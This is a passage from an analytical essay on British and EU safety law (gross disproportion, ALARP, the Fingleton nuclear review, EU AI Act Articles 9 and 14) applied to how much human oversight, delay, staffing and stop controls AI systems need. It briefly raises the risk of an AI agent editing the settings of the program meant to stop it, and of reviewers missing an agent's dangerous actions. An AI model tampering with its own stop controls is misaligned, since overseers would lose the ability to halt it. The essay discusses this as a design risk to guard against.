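Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" (paragraph 84), because the Act only required the employer to show that he had done all that was reasonably practicable. He was criticising Smith's phrase, and the word "gross" does not appear in the passage, but Fingleton quotes the remark as a criticism of "gross disproportion". So does *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), an article by a solicitor at Burges Salmon. Their reading is still natural, because a judge who thinks "substantial" is too strict a standard would presumably think the same of "gross".

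It is harder to show that the court agreed with him. The employers won by three to two, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) records, with Lord Mance in the majority. Lord Dyson, also in the majority, adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark itself. He accepted Smith's description of Edwards as the classic statement of the test, and quoted Lord Justice Tucker's comment there that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. Lord Saville agreed with Lord Mance and Lord Dyson in a few lines and did not mention the point.

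The remark was also unnecessary to the result. The majority held that "safe" depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, so a factory that met the 1972 code was generally safe. The judges therefore did not need to decide what was reasonably practicable. Such comments do not normally bind later courts, although Fingleton reports that some people think this one does.

Even as a statement of the law, Lord Mance's approach does not weigh cost and benefit equally. He wanted courts to weigh the nature, gravity and imminence of the risk against the proportionality of the precautions. He also cited Lord Keith's doubt, in *Marshall v Gotham*, that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle the matter alone. Someone who followed Lord Mance would make an open judgement, and could reasonably require a measure that costs twice as much as the harm it prevents.

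A month after the decision, Cetnik and Keen (2011), in *Back to the future?*, suggested that it might affect how courts interpret statutes more generally. The decision has not changed the approach of the regulators HSE and ONR, which still ask for gross disproportion. Fingleton cites no later judgment that resolves the question.

Two of the employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, were liable from 1985, five years before the others. By early 1983 they had understood that noise below 90 decibels could damage some workers' hearing, so they could no longer rely on the code. An AI company whose own tests show that its reviewers miss half of an agent's dangerous actions might find it equally hard to rely on a weaker industry standard.

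### The Learned Hand formula

American negligence law has a well-known version of the even balance. Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke adrift while the man in charge of it was away. A person is negligent if they leave out a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

P × L should include only the part of the expected loss that the precaution would remove. Suppose an AI agent that pays a firm's bills has a 1 in 20 chance each year of sending £1 million of a client's money to a fraudster. The expected loss is £50,000 a year. A clerk who checks the payments would cost £30,000 a year and catch half of these frauds, removing £25,000 of the expected loss. The formula therefore does not require the firm to hire the clerk, though it would if P × L included the full £50,000.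 With a disproportion factor of 3, the firm would have to hire the clerk, because £30,000 is less than three times £25,000.

If British safety law weighed cost and benefit evenly, it would still be stricter than ordinary negligence in one respect. In a negligence claim the injured person normally has to prove that the defendant should have done more, whereas section 40 of the 1974 Act would still leave the burden of proof with the duty-holder.

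Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* Digest, applies the formula to people who supervise AI. Here B includes the time and mental effort a person needs to check the system's output. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours from patterns in scans that human eyes cannot see, a doctor cannot confirm the result by looking at the same scan, however long they take. Htin says that B then "approaches infinity", so the formula either stops working or, as some argue, excuses the hospital altogether.

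Htin also describes overseers who could check the output but cannot stay alert enough to do it. People get worse at spotting problems when they watch a system that is usually right. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after the autothrottle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor their engine instruments for several minutes. In a simulated fire in 2016, every participant followed a guide robot towards a blocked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a safe exit was clearly marked. Htin argues that a law requiring such supervision sets people up to fail and then blames them, which makes the overseer a "liability sponge" for the designer's mistakes.

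The burden is infinite in the example only because the example includes a single precaution. The doctor cannot check the scan by eye, but the hospital could order a second kind of scan or a biopsy, both at ordinary prices. The formula should compare the cost of each test with the harm it would prevent. Otherwise a designer could escape the duty to provide oversight by making a system too opaque for anyone to check.

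Htin's solution is to define the burden as the cost of steps that a court can verify. Deployers would have to design the human's job around what people can do, for example by making judges write down their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. They would also have to train staff for the system's failures. Developers would have to show that they had followed a recognised technical standard. If they could not, a court would presume negligence after an unexplained harm. Both would monitor the system in use and report failures, which would give courts better figures for P.

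These duties are sensible, but not all of them follow from the formula. Htin writes that a deployer's breach is "mathematically evident" if the deployer skipped the design steps to save money and harm followed. This leaves out P, the probability of harm. Even a cheap step might not be worth taking if the harm was extremely unlikely, and one occurrence does not establish how likely it was. Htin criticises courts elsewhere in the article for the same kind of hindsight.

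### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

Fingleton's review has done more than Baker to put the even balance on the political agenda. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the review's taskforce in February 2025, and Fingleton, an economist, made 47 recommendations that November. He concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because companies and regulators had taken ALARP too far.

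ONR's target is for a nuclear site to add no more than 0.02 millisieverts a year to the radiation dose of anyone living nearby. ONR calculates this by dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk of death, one in a million a year, by an assumed 5% risk of death for each sievert. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, about 130 times the target, according to *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's response to Fingleton. Officially, the target is a point beyond which ONR's inspectors need not press for lower doses, but Fingleton found that both inspectors and companies try to reach it. ONR lowered some of its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

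Fingleton also describes the British approval process for Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected to how high the design would lift its spent fuel, citing a 30 cm limit at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different reactor. One alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. In the same process, the company added costly air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

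These cases show waste, but they do not show that the gross disproportion test caused it. Fingleton calls the alternatives to the lifting design "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test already ruled them out. He also praises the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which saved about £94 million and nine months under the current law by arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection on a new building. The main problem seems to be that companies rarely argue, because they expect a dispute with the regulator to cost more than the extra measure. Most of their ALARP assessments also include little analysis of cost.

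Recommendation 8 nevertheless asks ministers to use secondary legislation under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of "what is proportionate". Duty-holders would consider the hazard's nature and likelihood, the degree of harm, the number of people it could affect, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. They would also consider official guidance and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. According to Nail, the wording is "substantively identical" to a test that Burges Salmon proposed to the taskforce.

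This list contains no weights, so it may not produce an even balance. A regulator could weigh cost and benefit equally (a factor of 1), or could follow Lord Justice Tucker and give cost less weight as the risk rises. Fingleton also wants HSE's guidance to "err on the side of proportionality", which is puzzling because proportionality describes the balance rather than one side of it.

Fingleton supports the change by arguing that other countries do not use gross disproportion, which makes the UK an outlier. That may be true of radiation protection, where the international commission that sets the standards refers to "proportionate" decisions. It is not true of safety law generally, since the New South Wales statute uses the words "grossly disproportionate".

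### The promised definition

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but its March 2026 response differed from Recommendation 8. Fingleton wanted to remove the term "grossly disproportionate", while the government said it would define it in legislation to make it easier for nuclear employers to apply. In a statement republished in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers spoke instead of clarifying how "proportionality" should apply to nuclear work under the 1974 Act, which could mean either defining "grossly disproportionate" or removing it.

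The response also gets the existing test backwards. It says that duty-holders must take a measure provided that the *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to the *cost*. Read literally, this would excuse a designer from fitting a £10 stop button that would save a thousand lives, because the benefit is so much larger than the cost. Under *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a duty-holder may omit a precaution only where its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The mistake is presumably a slip, but it would matter a great deal if it were repeated in the legislation.

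The government planned to consult on the definition by summer 2026 and finish any changes by the end of the year. Separately, an expert panel was to report by June on how the nuclear industry should interpret "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" risk. According to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026), the risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September, and only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly.

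Other parts of the reform have moved faster. A different panel, chaired by Lord Vallance, first met in July to oversee progress, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). ONR has published a policy on how its inspectors use relevant good practice, which may do more about the ratchet than a new definition would. It has also consulted on its main principles for assessing nuclear safety and expects to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026).

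The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave very little detail, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026), a late July briefing. The barristers thought the Bill might need to amend the 1974 Act or create a power to make the new definition, and warned that Recommendation 8 could change the test in every high-hazard industry the Act covers. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the target for the whole programme, though delay was a concern.

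If the definition covers only nuclear sites, "reasonably practicable" could mean different things for a reactor and a warehouse robot under the same Act, and AI designers would still face the gross disproportion test. If it covers everyone, a reform that Fingleton justified with evidence from reactors would also reduce the oversight that factories and software companies must provide.

### The critics' reply

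Critics object to the assumption that the present caution is mostly waste. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) accepts that the current system is complex and slow, but warns that describing caution as inefficiency shifts the baseline from which regulators judge what is proportionate. It also raises the concern that stronger ministerial direction will weaken regulators' independence. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex go further in a policy brief in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They say the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence, play down safety risks and deny any trade-offs.

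Strict regulation sometimes catches a bad design. Bishop (2025), an engineer who has assessed nuclear control systems for decades, agrees in *Nuclear regulations in transition* that ALARP can make designs more complex and expensive. But he recalls a design that failed assessment because it let a less critical system modify the behaviour of a more critical one. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, for instance by letting an agent edit the settings of the program meant to stop it. A designer might struggle to estimate how much harm separating the two would prevent, and if the estimate is too low, weighing cost and benefit evenly gives less protection than a test weighted towards safety.

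The strongest evidence for the critics may be Fingleton's own account of current practice. He reports that the nuclear industry uses much the same sliding scale as HSE's major hazards inspectors, with a factor of 1 at the target level. An even balance would therefore change almost nothing at the low-risk end, where the filters and the 0.02 millisievert target belong. It would mostly remove protection from people who already face the greatest risk.

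### What would change for delay, staffing and interruptibility

Of the forms of oversight, delay would be cut back the most if designers weighed cost and benefit evenly, because a pause holds up every harmless action along with the few harmful ones. Suppose an AI agent moves customers' money, and its mistakes would cost them £64,000 a month if nobody checked. For each ten minutes that the agent holds its payments, reviewers catch half of the remaining mistakes, and each ten minutes of delay costs the company £3,500 a month.

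| Disproportion factor | Length of hold | Cost of hold per month | Harm remaining per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | £14,000 | £4,000 |
| 3 | 50 minutes | £17,500 | £2,000 |
| 10 | 70 minutes | £24,500 | £500 |

Moving from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1 saves the company £10,500 a month and costs its customers £3,500. Supporters of the even balance would see this as a clear gain, and critics would ask why the customers should pay for it.

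In this example, doubling either the factor or the estimate of harm always adds ten minutes to the hold. An operator who used a factor of 10 but underestimated the harm tenfold would therefore get the same 40-minute hold as one who used a factor of 1 and the right estimate. So supporters of an even balance have to care a great deal about honest estimates. A company could allow for doubt by averaging over the possible values and have someone independent check the result, but if it did neither, it would lose the margin that the factor used to provide.

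For staffing, weighing cost and benefit evenly favours sending reviewers only the cases that matter. If a human check costs £2 and catches a mistake in 1 payment out of 1,000, it is required only for payments above £2,000. Requiring checks that cost up to 10 times their expected benefit lowers the threshold to £200, so the company needs more reviewers or must have each one check more. Overloaded reviewers miss more, so a higher threshold, with fewer and more varied cases, might sometimes catch more mistakes. That depends on how alert the reviewers stay, which the company would have to measure.

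Most stop controls would still be required if cost and benefit were weighed evenly, because a designer pays for them largely once and can use them against many kinds of failure. The change would affect systems that people already use. Suppose a stop control would prevent £100,000 of harm, and costs £40,000 to include in the original design or £400,000 to add later. Under even weighing, it is required in the original design but not as a later addition, while under a factor of 10 it is required in both cases.

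## Building whatever is possible, whatever the cost

Suppose a stop control would prevent £100,000 of harm but would cost £4 million to add to a system already in use. A company may leave it out whether it weighs cost and benefit evenly or applies a disproportion factor of 10. Under a duty to reduce risk as far as possible (AFAP), the company must install it, because the duty depends only on whether the control can be built. The European Commission has argued for this kind of duty in workplace safety and for medical devices, and it put the words "as far as possible" into its 2021 draft of the EU AI Act.

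### The case for ignoring expense

Any disproportion factor limits how much a company must spend to prevent a death. If preventing a death is worth £2.5 million and the factor is 10, a company may leave a danger in place whenever removing it would cost more than £25 million for each death prevented. People who favour AFAP object to letting a worker die so that a company can keep its money, whatever the limit. A factor of 100 would raise the limit to £250 million without answering that objection.

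The objection is stronger where the harm has no official price. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so it covers software that wrongly casts doubt on an asylum seeker's story or rejects job applicants because of their ethnic background. The company knows to the nearest pound what a second reviewer would cost but has no accepted figure for the harm, so it will often give the cost more weight.

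Ignoring cost also deals with exaggerated estimates more thoroughly than a disproportion factor does, because a company gains nothing by inflating a cost estimate that does not count. This argument rests mainly on incentives, but there is some evidence that official figures understate the risk. *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, a March 2007 article from the European trade unions' research institute, ETUI-REHS, compares two British injury rates. Employers had reported 412 accidents causing at least three days' absence per 100,000 workers, while a report published by HSE in 2006 estimated the true rate at 1,300. A company that relied on the reported rate would underestimate the risk more than threefold, enough to cancel out a disproportion factor of 3.

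ETUI-REHS also argues that the word "reasonably" draws attention away from design. Two men resurfacing the A66 died when their lighting tower, which extended to 9.1 metres, touched power cables 7.5 metres above the ground. In *R v HTM* (2006) the Court of Appeal let the employer cite the men's training and the instructions at the base of the tower to argue that it could not have foreseen their mistake. ETUI-REHS objects that the judges did not consider shorter towers or a different site layout. A designer who sells an AI agent with a warning to watch it closely is relying on much the same defence. But cost was not an issue in the case, and Britain's nuclear regulator already expects companies to remove a hazard before relying on people to avoid it.

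*Latimer v AEC* (1953), another of its examples, is a harder case for both sides. A worker fell on a factory floor that was slippery with oil. The employer did not have to close the factory, because the loss would have been too great when the danger was a possible fracture, though the answer would have been different if the danger had been fire. Under a literal AFAP duty, the factory would have had to close, since closing it was possible. Some people would welcome that result, but many would think it excessive for a slippery floor.

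### Commission v United Kingdom

In 2005 the European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice to have "so far as is reasonably practicable" declared incompatible with European law, having first complained to Britain in 1997. The EU's Framework Directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. According to its preamble, this aim should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". Member states may excuse employers only for unusual and unforeseeable events beyond their control, or for exceptional events whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided.

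The legislative history gave it some support. Early European safety directives included a "reasonably practicable" qualifier, but later ones, including the Framework Directive, did not. According to ETUI-REHS, the Commission, the European Parliament and a large majority of member states deliberately dropped the qualifier between 1987 and 1989.

Britain replied that the directive could not require a risk-free workplace, and that the gross disproportion test gave employers only a narrow defence. It also pointed to its low accident rate, a claim that ETUI-REHS disputed with its injury figures.

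In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission described the employer's duty as absolute but accepted that it did not mean zero risk, and that an employer might find some risks so small that they needed no precautions. It mainly argued that the employer should still be responsible if an accident happened. The European Court of Justice held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not made clear what else the duty required. It therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether employers may consider the cost of a precaution.

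HSE's news release, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), fairly reported that the court had upheld a key element of British law, but the court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had taken a different view of the principle. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, explains that Mengozzi also rejected liability without fault, but thought the test should be whether it is "technically feasible" to eliminate or reduce the risk. On that view, employers could not weigh costs against workers' health, even if, as Britain maintained, the calculation rarely favoured them.

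An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court, though McDonald called this one highly persuasive and expected the court to accept the same argument if the Commission brought it again. A duty based on technical feasibility would also have avoided the Commission's difficulty, because an employer who has done everything current technology allows has complied, even if someone is later hurt.

### Medical devices

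Three years later, the Commission took up the same issue with medical device manufacturers. European directives required them to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the international risk management standard, ISO 14971, allowed ALARP. In November 2010 the Commission formally objected to the standard, a month after a regular review had confirmed it by a broad majority.

CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), the European edition of the standard, kept the main text but added Annexes Z, which list where the standard departs from the directives. According to these annexes, manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". Neither manufacturers nor notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify devices, may use ALARP to bring in such considerations.

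The annexes also bar manufacturers from ignoring negligible risks. Even after safer design has made a risk acceptable, manufacturers must add protective measures and information for users unless these would not improve safety. They cannot claim that the information reduces the risk further, so telling hospital staff to check an AI's diagnoses carefully would not count as a further reduction.

The certifiers did not know how to apply this. In the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), a working group described "significant confusion" about where to stop reducing a risk before selling a product. It feared that patients would lose access to safe and affordable devices. Twelve of its 18 members came from manufacturers or their trade associations, so its worry about expense is unsurprising. But its legal point was sound,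 because the preamble to the main device directive had always said that manufacturers should take account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection.

The group proposed that a manufacturer could stop adding safety measures once it had met a harmonised standard or, if there was none, another recognised standard. If neither existed, it could set its own criteria from past data, best medical practice and the state of the art. Under the proposal, it could also stop when further measures would not improve safety. The Commission did not accept the paper.

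The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 kept "as far as possible" but defined it to mean that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as they can without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. An electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, would be safer at very low power, but it would no longer cut, so the manufacturer need not go that far. The definition is about the patient's risk relative to the patient's benefit and does not mention the manufacturer's costs.

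### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management for high-risk systems, closely followed the device regulation but, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out, left out its definition of reducing risks "as far as possible". AI providers would therefore have had to meet that standard with nothing in the text to protect their systems' usefulness. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both proposed qualifications, and several survive in the final Act.

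| Subject | Commission's draft, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 | Who proposed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | "known and foreseeable" | "known and the reasonably foreseeable" | Parliament |
| Risks that Article 9 covers | No further limit | Only those that design, development or technical information may have "reasonably mitigated or eliminated" | Council |
| Measures to adopt | "suitable" | "appropriate and targeted" | Parliament |
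| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | Parliament |

The negotiators left out some of the Parliament's other proposals. One would have required only that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final text omits "reasonably". Another would have had providers weigh measures against the system's potential benefits and goals.

The final wording supports either a strict or a flexible reading. On the strict reading, "technically" excludes cost, as it did in Mengozzi's opinion 16 years before the Parliament proposed the phrase. The negotiators also had a proposal to weigh benefits and did not adopt it. On the flexible reading, which is close to Teichmann's ALARP interpretation, "reasonably" and "appropriate" let the provider consider cost. Article 9 also calls for "an appropriate balance" when providers implement the Act's requirements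 together.

The two readings would produce different systems. Suppose a company provides software that ranks emergency calls. It could help dispatchers spot mistakes sooner by showing them the caller's words that led to each ranking, but this would double the cost of running the software. The feature is technically feasible, so on the strict reading the provider must include it. On the flexible reading, the provider could first consider how many mistakes the feature would prevent.

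The strict reading fits the words about design better. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate, and this limit seems meant to exclude problems outside the provider's reach, such as a hospital's habit of ignoring alarms. It would be odd if the same word excused a provider from addressing a risk that it could remove by spending more. But the technical feasibility requirement applies only to design and development. For risks that design cannot eliminate, the provider must add mitigation and control measures "where appropriate", which leaves more room for judgement. No court has yet had to choose between the readings, because the provisions do not yet apply.

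### Article 14 and human oversight

Article 9 of the EU AI Act deals with risk in general, while Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

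As with Article 9, the negotiators qualified the Commission's draft. The draft required overseers to be able to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, while the final text requires them to be able to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Providers must give overseers this and other abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", rather than "as appropriate to the circumstances" as in the draft. A new sentence requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. However, the negotiators made the stop function more demanding by adding that the "stop" button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

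These changes make oversight a matter of degree, as the EU had treated it from early on. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this approach to the Commission's expert group on AI, which thought that more intensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision. They also see a limit to this flexibility, because Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act already classes as high-risk, and a provider of such a system cannot easily argue that it needs little oversight.

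Article 14 does not mention cost either, but "commensurate" allows some comparisons that AFAP would exclude. A literal AFAP duty would require every possible oversight measure for both a system that sorts university applications and one that guides a surgeon. Under Article 14, the provider can offer less oversight for the applications system because less is at stake, but not necessarily because oversight is expensive.

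### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, which they can only do if they have time. Suppose a recruitment system emails rejections as soon as it has scored the applications. The recruiter can then override a score only after the applicant has received the rejection. A provider that took Article 14 seriously would hold the emails until the recruiter had had a chance to review the scores, or at least make the rejection easy to withdraw. The Act sets no minimum length for this delay.

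The provider also influences staffing through the interface and the instructions for use. The provider must enable overseers to monitor the system, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not limit how many cases one person may handle. It sets a number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, normally two people for each identification.

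The Act is less clear on whether the deployer must have anyone overseeing the system at all. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter In Principle, points out that the Act specifies whom deployers must assign to oversight but does not expressly require them to carry it out. The article calls this an "essential defect", but concludes that the duty exists anyway because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. A provider that wrote poor instructions could therefore weaken the deployer's duty as well as its own product.

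For interruptibility, the provider must enable overseers to intervene or bring the system to a safe halt, again as appropriate and proportionate. Article 14 also lets providers build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Relying on a careful deployer instead of a built-in stop would be hard to justify for a system that acts faster than people can, because a deployer cannot usually add a safe stop to someone else's software.

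None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the preamble are late standards, slow progress in setting up national authorities and the prospect of much higher implementation costs. The legislators therefore considered cost when they set the dates, even if providers may not consider it when they design their systems.

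A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. It could launch a recruitment system without a proper stop function in November 2027 and still sell it in 2030. It would also have a reason not to improve the system, since a significant redesign would make the full requirements apply.

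The Omnibus also moves machinery largely out of the AI Act, probably including the automated vehicles in the port yard. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission may limit specific AI Act requirements where the product's own law gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. If it limited the risk-management requirements for medical devices, it would have to decide whether reducing risk without harming the benefit-risk ratio protects people as well as reducing it "as far as technically feasible".

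### Where AFAP stops

The most common objection to AFAP is that a provider can always add one more measure. In the earlier example, an AI agent's payment mistakes would cost customers £64,000 a month, and every ten minutes of delay halves that harm. After a two-hour hold, the remaining harm is about £16 a month. Another ten minutes would cost the company £3,500 a month and prevent £8 of harm. Because it would still reduce the risk, a literal AFAP duty requires it, along with every further ten-minute extension.

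Under the device regulation's definition, AFAP can have a definite stopping point without considering the company's costs, provided that each extra precaution eventually harms the people it is meant to protect. Customers want their bills paid on time, and a long enough hold would hurt them more than the mistakes it catches. If each ten minutes of delay costs them £100 a month in late fees, the ninth ten minutes is worth having because it prevents £125 of harm, but the tenth is not because it prevents only £62.50. The hold should therefore last 90 minutes. A disproportion factor of 10 led to 70 minutes because it counted the company's £3,500.

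That condition often fails for staffing. A third or tenth reviewer costs the company money, but takes nothing from customers unless the company raises its price. If it does, some customers may have to do without the system. The certifiers had the same worry about patients, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote ISO guidance that lets a manufacturer consider whether a measure would make a device too expensive to be available, but not use this to justify unnecessary risk. A defender of AFAP can accept that expense may reduce access and still insist that the company show that people would go without the system, rather than that its profits would fall.

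Fraser and Bello y Villarino also argue that AFAP hides judgements about cost instead of removing them. Certifiers accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible. BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* notes that the device directives linked the two ideas. But the Commission's draft definition of "state of the art" for AI standards leaves unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it. For medical devices, the term seems to mean something like current good practice. Companies rarely adopt measures they cannot afford, so cost helps to determine what counts as good practice without anyone having to write the calculation down. Some consultants advised device manufacturers to put any cost analysis in a separate document, though this does not show how many did so.

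The defender can reply that British law also hides cost, because HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to avoid relevant good practice. AFAP also prevents a company from using its own costs as an excuse. Once a competitor has shown that a better stop control works, every provider can build one, and none can refuse because of the price.

This reply works for established technologies but less well for AI oversight, which has little settled good practice. If a regulator read "as far as possible" as the state of the art, a provider could do only what its competitors currently did, which might be very little. The supposedly stricter duty would then protect people less than ALARP, which would still require the provider to justify each measure it left out. To avoid this, the regulator would have to ask what is technically possible, as Mengozzi proposed. Much will depend on whether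 the harmonised standards now being written do the same.

AFAP is easiest to defend for interruptibility. A provider can usually show whether its system halts safely, and a safe stop takes little away from users unless it triggers by mistake. A provider also cannot keep adding safe stops the way it can keep adding minutes to a pause or reviewers to a team. Ignoring cost may therefore be reasonable for the stop control, even to someone who thinks it unworkable for the rest of oversight.

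## Minimum oversight that no cost excuses

A fixed minimum, or floor, is the oversight capacity a system must have before anyone may run it. A company that cannot afford this minimum has a reason not to launch the system. Designers can weigh the costs of oversight beyond the floor in whatever way the law allows.

Suppose a company sells software that adjusts insulin pumps for 2,000 patients at home. The software occasionally calculates an unusual dose, which a nurse should check before the pump delivers it. The company employs nurses during the day but cannot afford the £300,000 a year that a night shift would cost. If the minimum is that a nurse must check every unusual dose, the company must switch the software off at night and let the pumps deliver a preset dose.

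### An inability of the designer's own making

The company's natural defence is that it cannot do what it cannot pay for. We do not usually blame people for failing to do the impossible, such as a surgeon who misses an operation because she is stuck in a lift. But if she had booked two operations for the same hour, we would blame her for the one she missed, although she could no more be in two theatres at once than climb out of the lift. The argument for a floor treats the company like the surgeon with two bookings:

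1. Inability does not excuse people who brought it on themselves by choices they could have made differently, if they knew or should have known what would follow.
2. The company chose how the software works, how much to spend on supervision and when to launch.
3. It knew that the pumps run all night and that some doses would need checking.
4. It could have enrolled fewer patients, offered a daytime service or waited until it had the money.
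5. So it cannot use its lack of night nurses as an excuse for running the software without them.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. A company can always decline to launch, so strictly speaking it can always obey a rule against running the software without a nurse.

These steps show that being short of money is no excuse, but they do not show that the nurses are worth £300,000, so they do not establish a floor. If night checks prevented one mild illness every ten years, the gross disproportion test would let any company, rich or poor, leave them out. A floor needs the further premise that people exposed to a system are entitled to some protection whatever it costs. Someone who rejects that premise can accept all five steps and still weigh the cost of the nurses against the harm they would prevent.

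The argument also fails if the company could not have foreseen needing the capacity. Suppose the pump's manufacturer changes a sensor without telling anyone, and unusual doses become ten times as common. The company would then be short of nurses, but not by choice. ONR expects duty-holders to assess only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control or influence, which would probably excuse the company for the first few nights. But once the company learns of the change, keeping the software running is a new choice.

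The company can act on that discovery only if it can switch the software off safely. Any designer can foresee that some faults will be unexpected, so the need for a stop control is much harder to dismiss as unforeseeable than the need for a nurse.

The excuse is narrower still when the possible harm is very severe. According to HSE, a severe earthquake is normally too unlikely for a duty-holder to consider, but a major hazard site should consider one because the earthquake could trigger an even greater catastrophe. A developer whose system could contribute to thousands of deaths would likewise have to plan for failures that the maker of a spelling checker could ignore.

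The argument applies only to whoever made the choices. If directors tell an engineer to drop the confirmation step a week before launch, the fault lies with the directors, because she did not set the budget or the date. If a hospital buys well-designed software and then dismisses the staff who were supposed to watch it, the hospital has caused its own inability to provide oversight.

### What the regulators' wording supports

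In describing how it evaluates possible regulations, HSE states that a duty-holder's ability to afford a measure is "not a legitimate factor" in assessing its cost, because everyone should compete on equal terms. ONR applies the same principle to individual companies, but it also allows for difficulty in finding the means, so a company that lacks money could claim it needs time to raise some.

The gross disproportion test ignores whether a company can afford a safeguard, but it still weighs the safeguard's cost against its benefit. Suppose night checks cost £300,000 a year and the disproportion factor is 3. If the checks would prevent £150,000 of harm a year, they cost twice their benefit, so the company must provide them or, if it can't afford them, not run the software at night. If they would prevent only £50,000 of harm, they cost six times their benefit, and the test doesn't require them.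 A floor would change the result only in the second case, by requiring the checks anyway.

The top level of HSE's tolerability framework supports the stricter rule. HSE refuses risks at that level in ordinary circumstances, whatever their benefits. It describes this as an "equity-based" criterion, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

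ONR says that cost-benefit analysis cannot justify intolerable risks. It also accepts that a risk may still be unacceptable after a company has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable. When ONR judges the risk from an ageing nuclear facility to be intolerable, it expects the operator to stop "unless there is no safer alternative", so an operator could have to close even after installing every proportionate safeguard.

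This support is limited because the 1974 Act does not contain the upper boundary, which HSE adopted as policy. The boundary also caps the risk of death without requiring any oversight, so a system with no supervisor could stay below it. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

HSE's withdrawn guidance for major chemical sites came closer to setting a minimum for oversight. It quoted the principle that controls must "as a minimum" implement authoritative good practice, whatever the estimated risk in the particular situation. Britain's licensing of adventure activities rests on a similar idea. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government proposed licences for commercial providers of certain activities, although few people had died doing them. Public consultation supported the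 proposal, and the rules took effect in 1996. HSE suggests that society expects a very high standard of care from people who run such activities for the young, an expectation that neither the death rate nor a cost-benefit analysis would reveal.

### Two people to confirm a match

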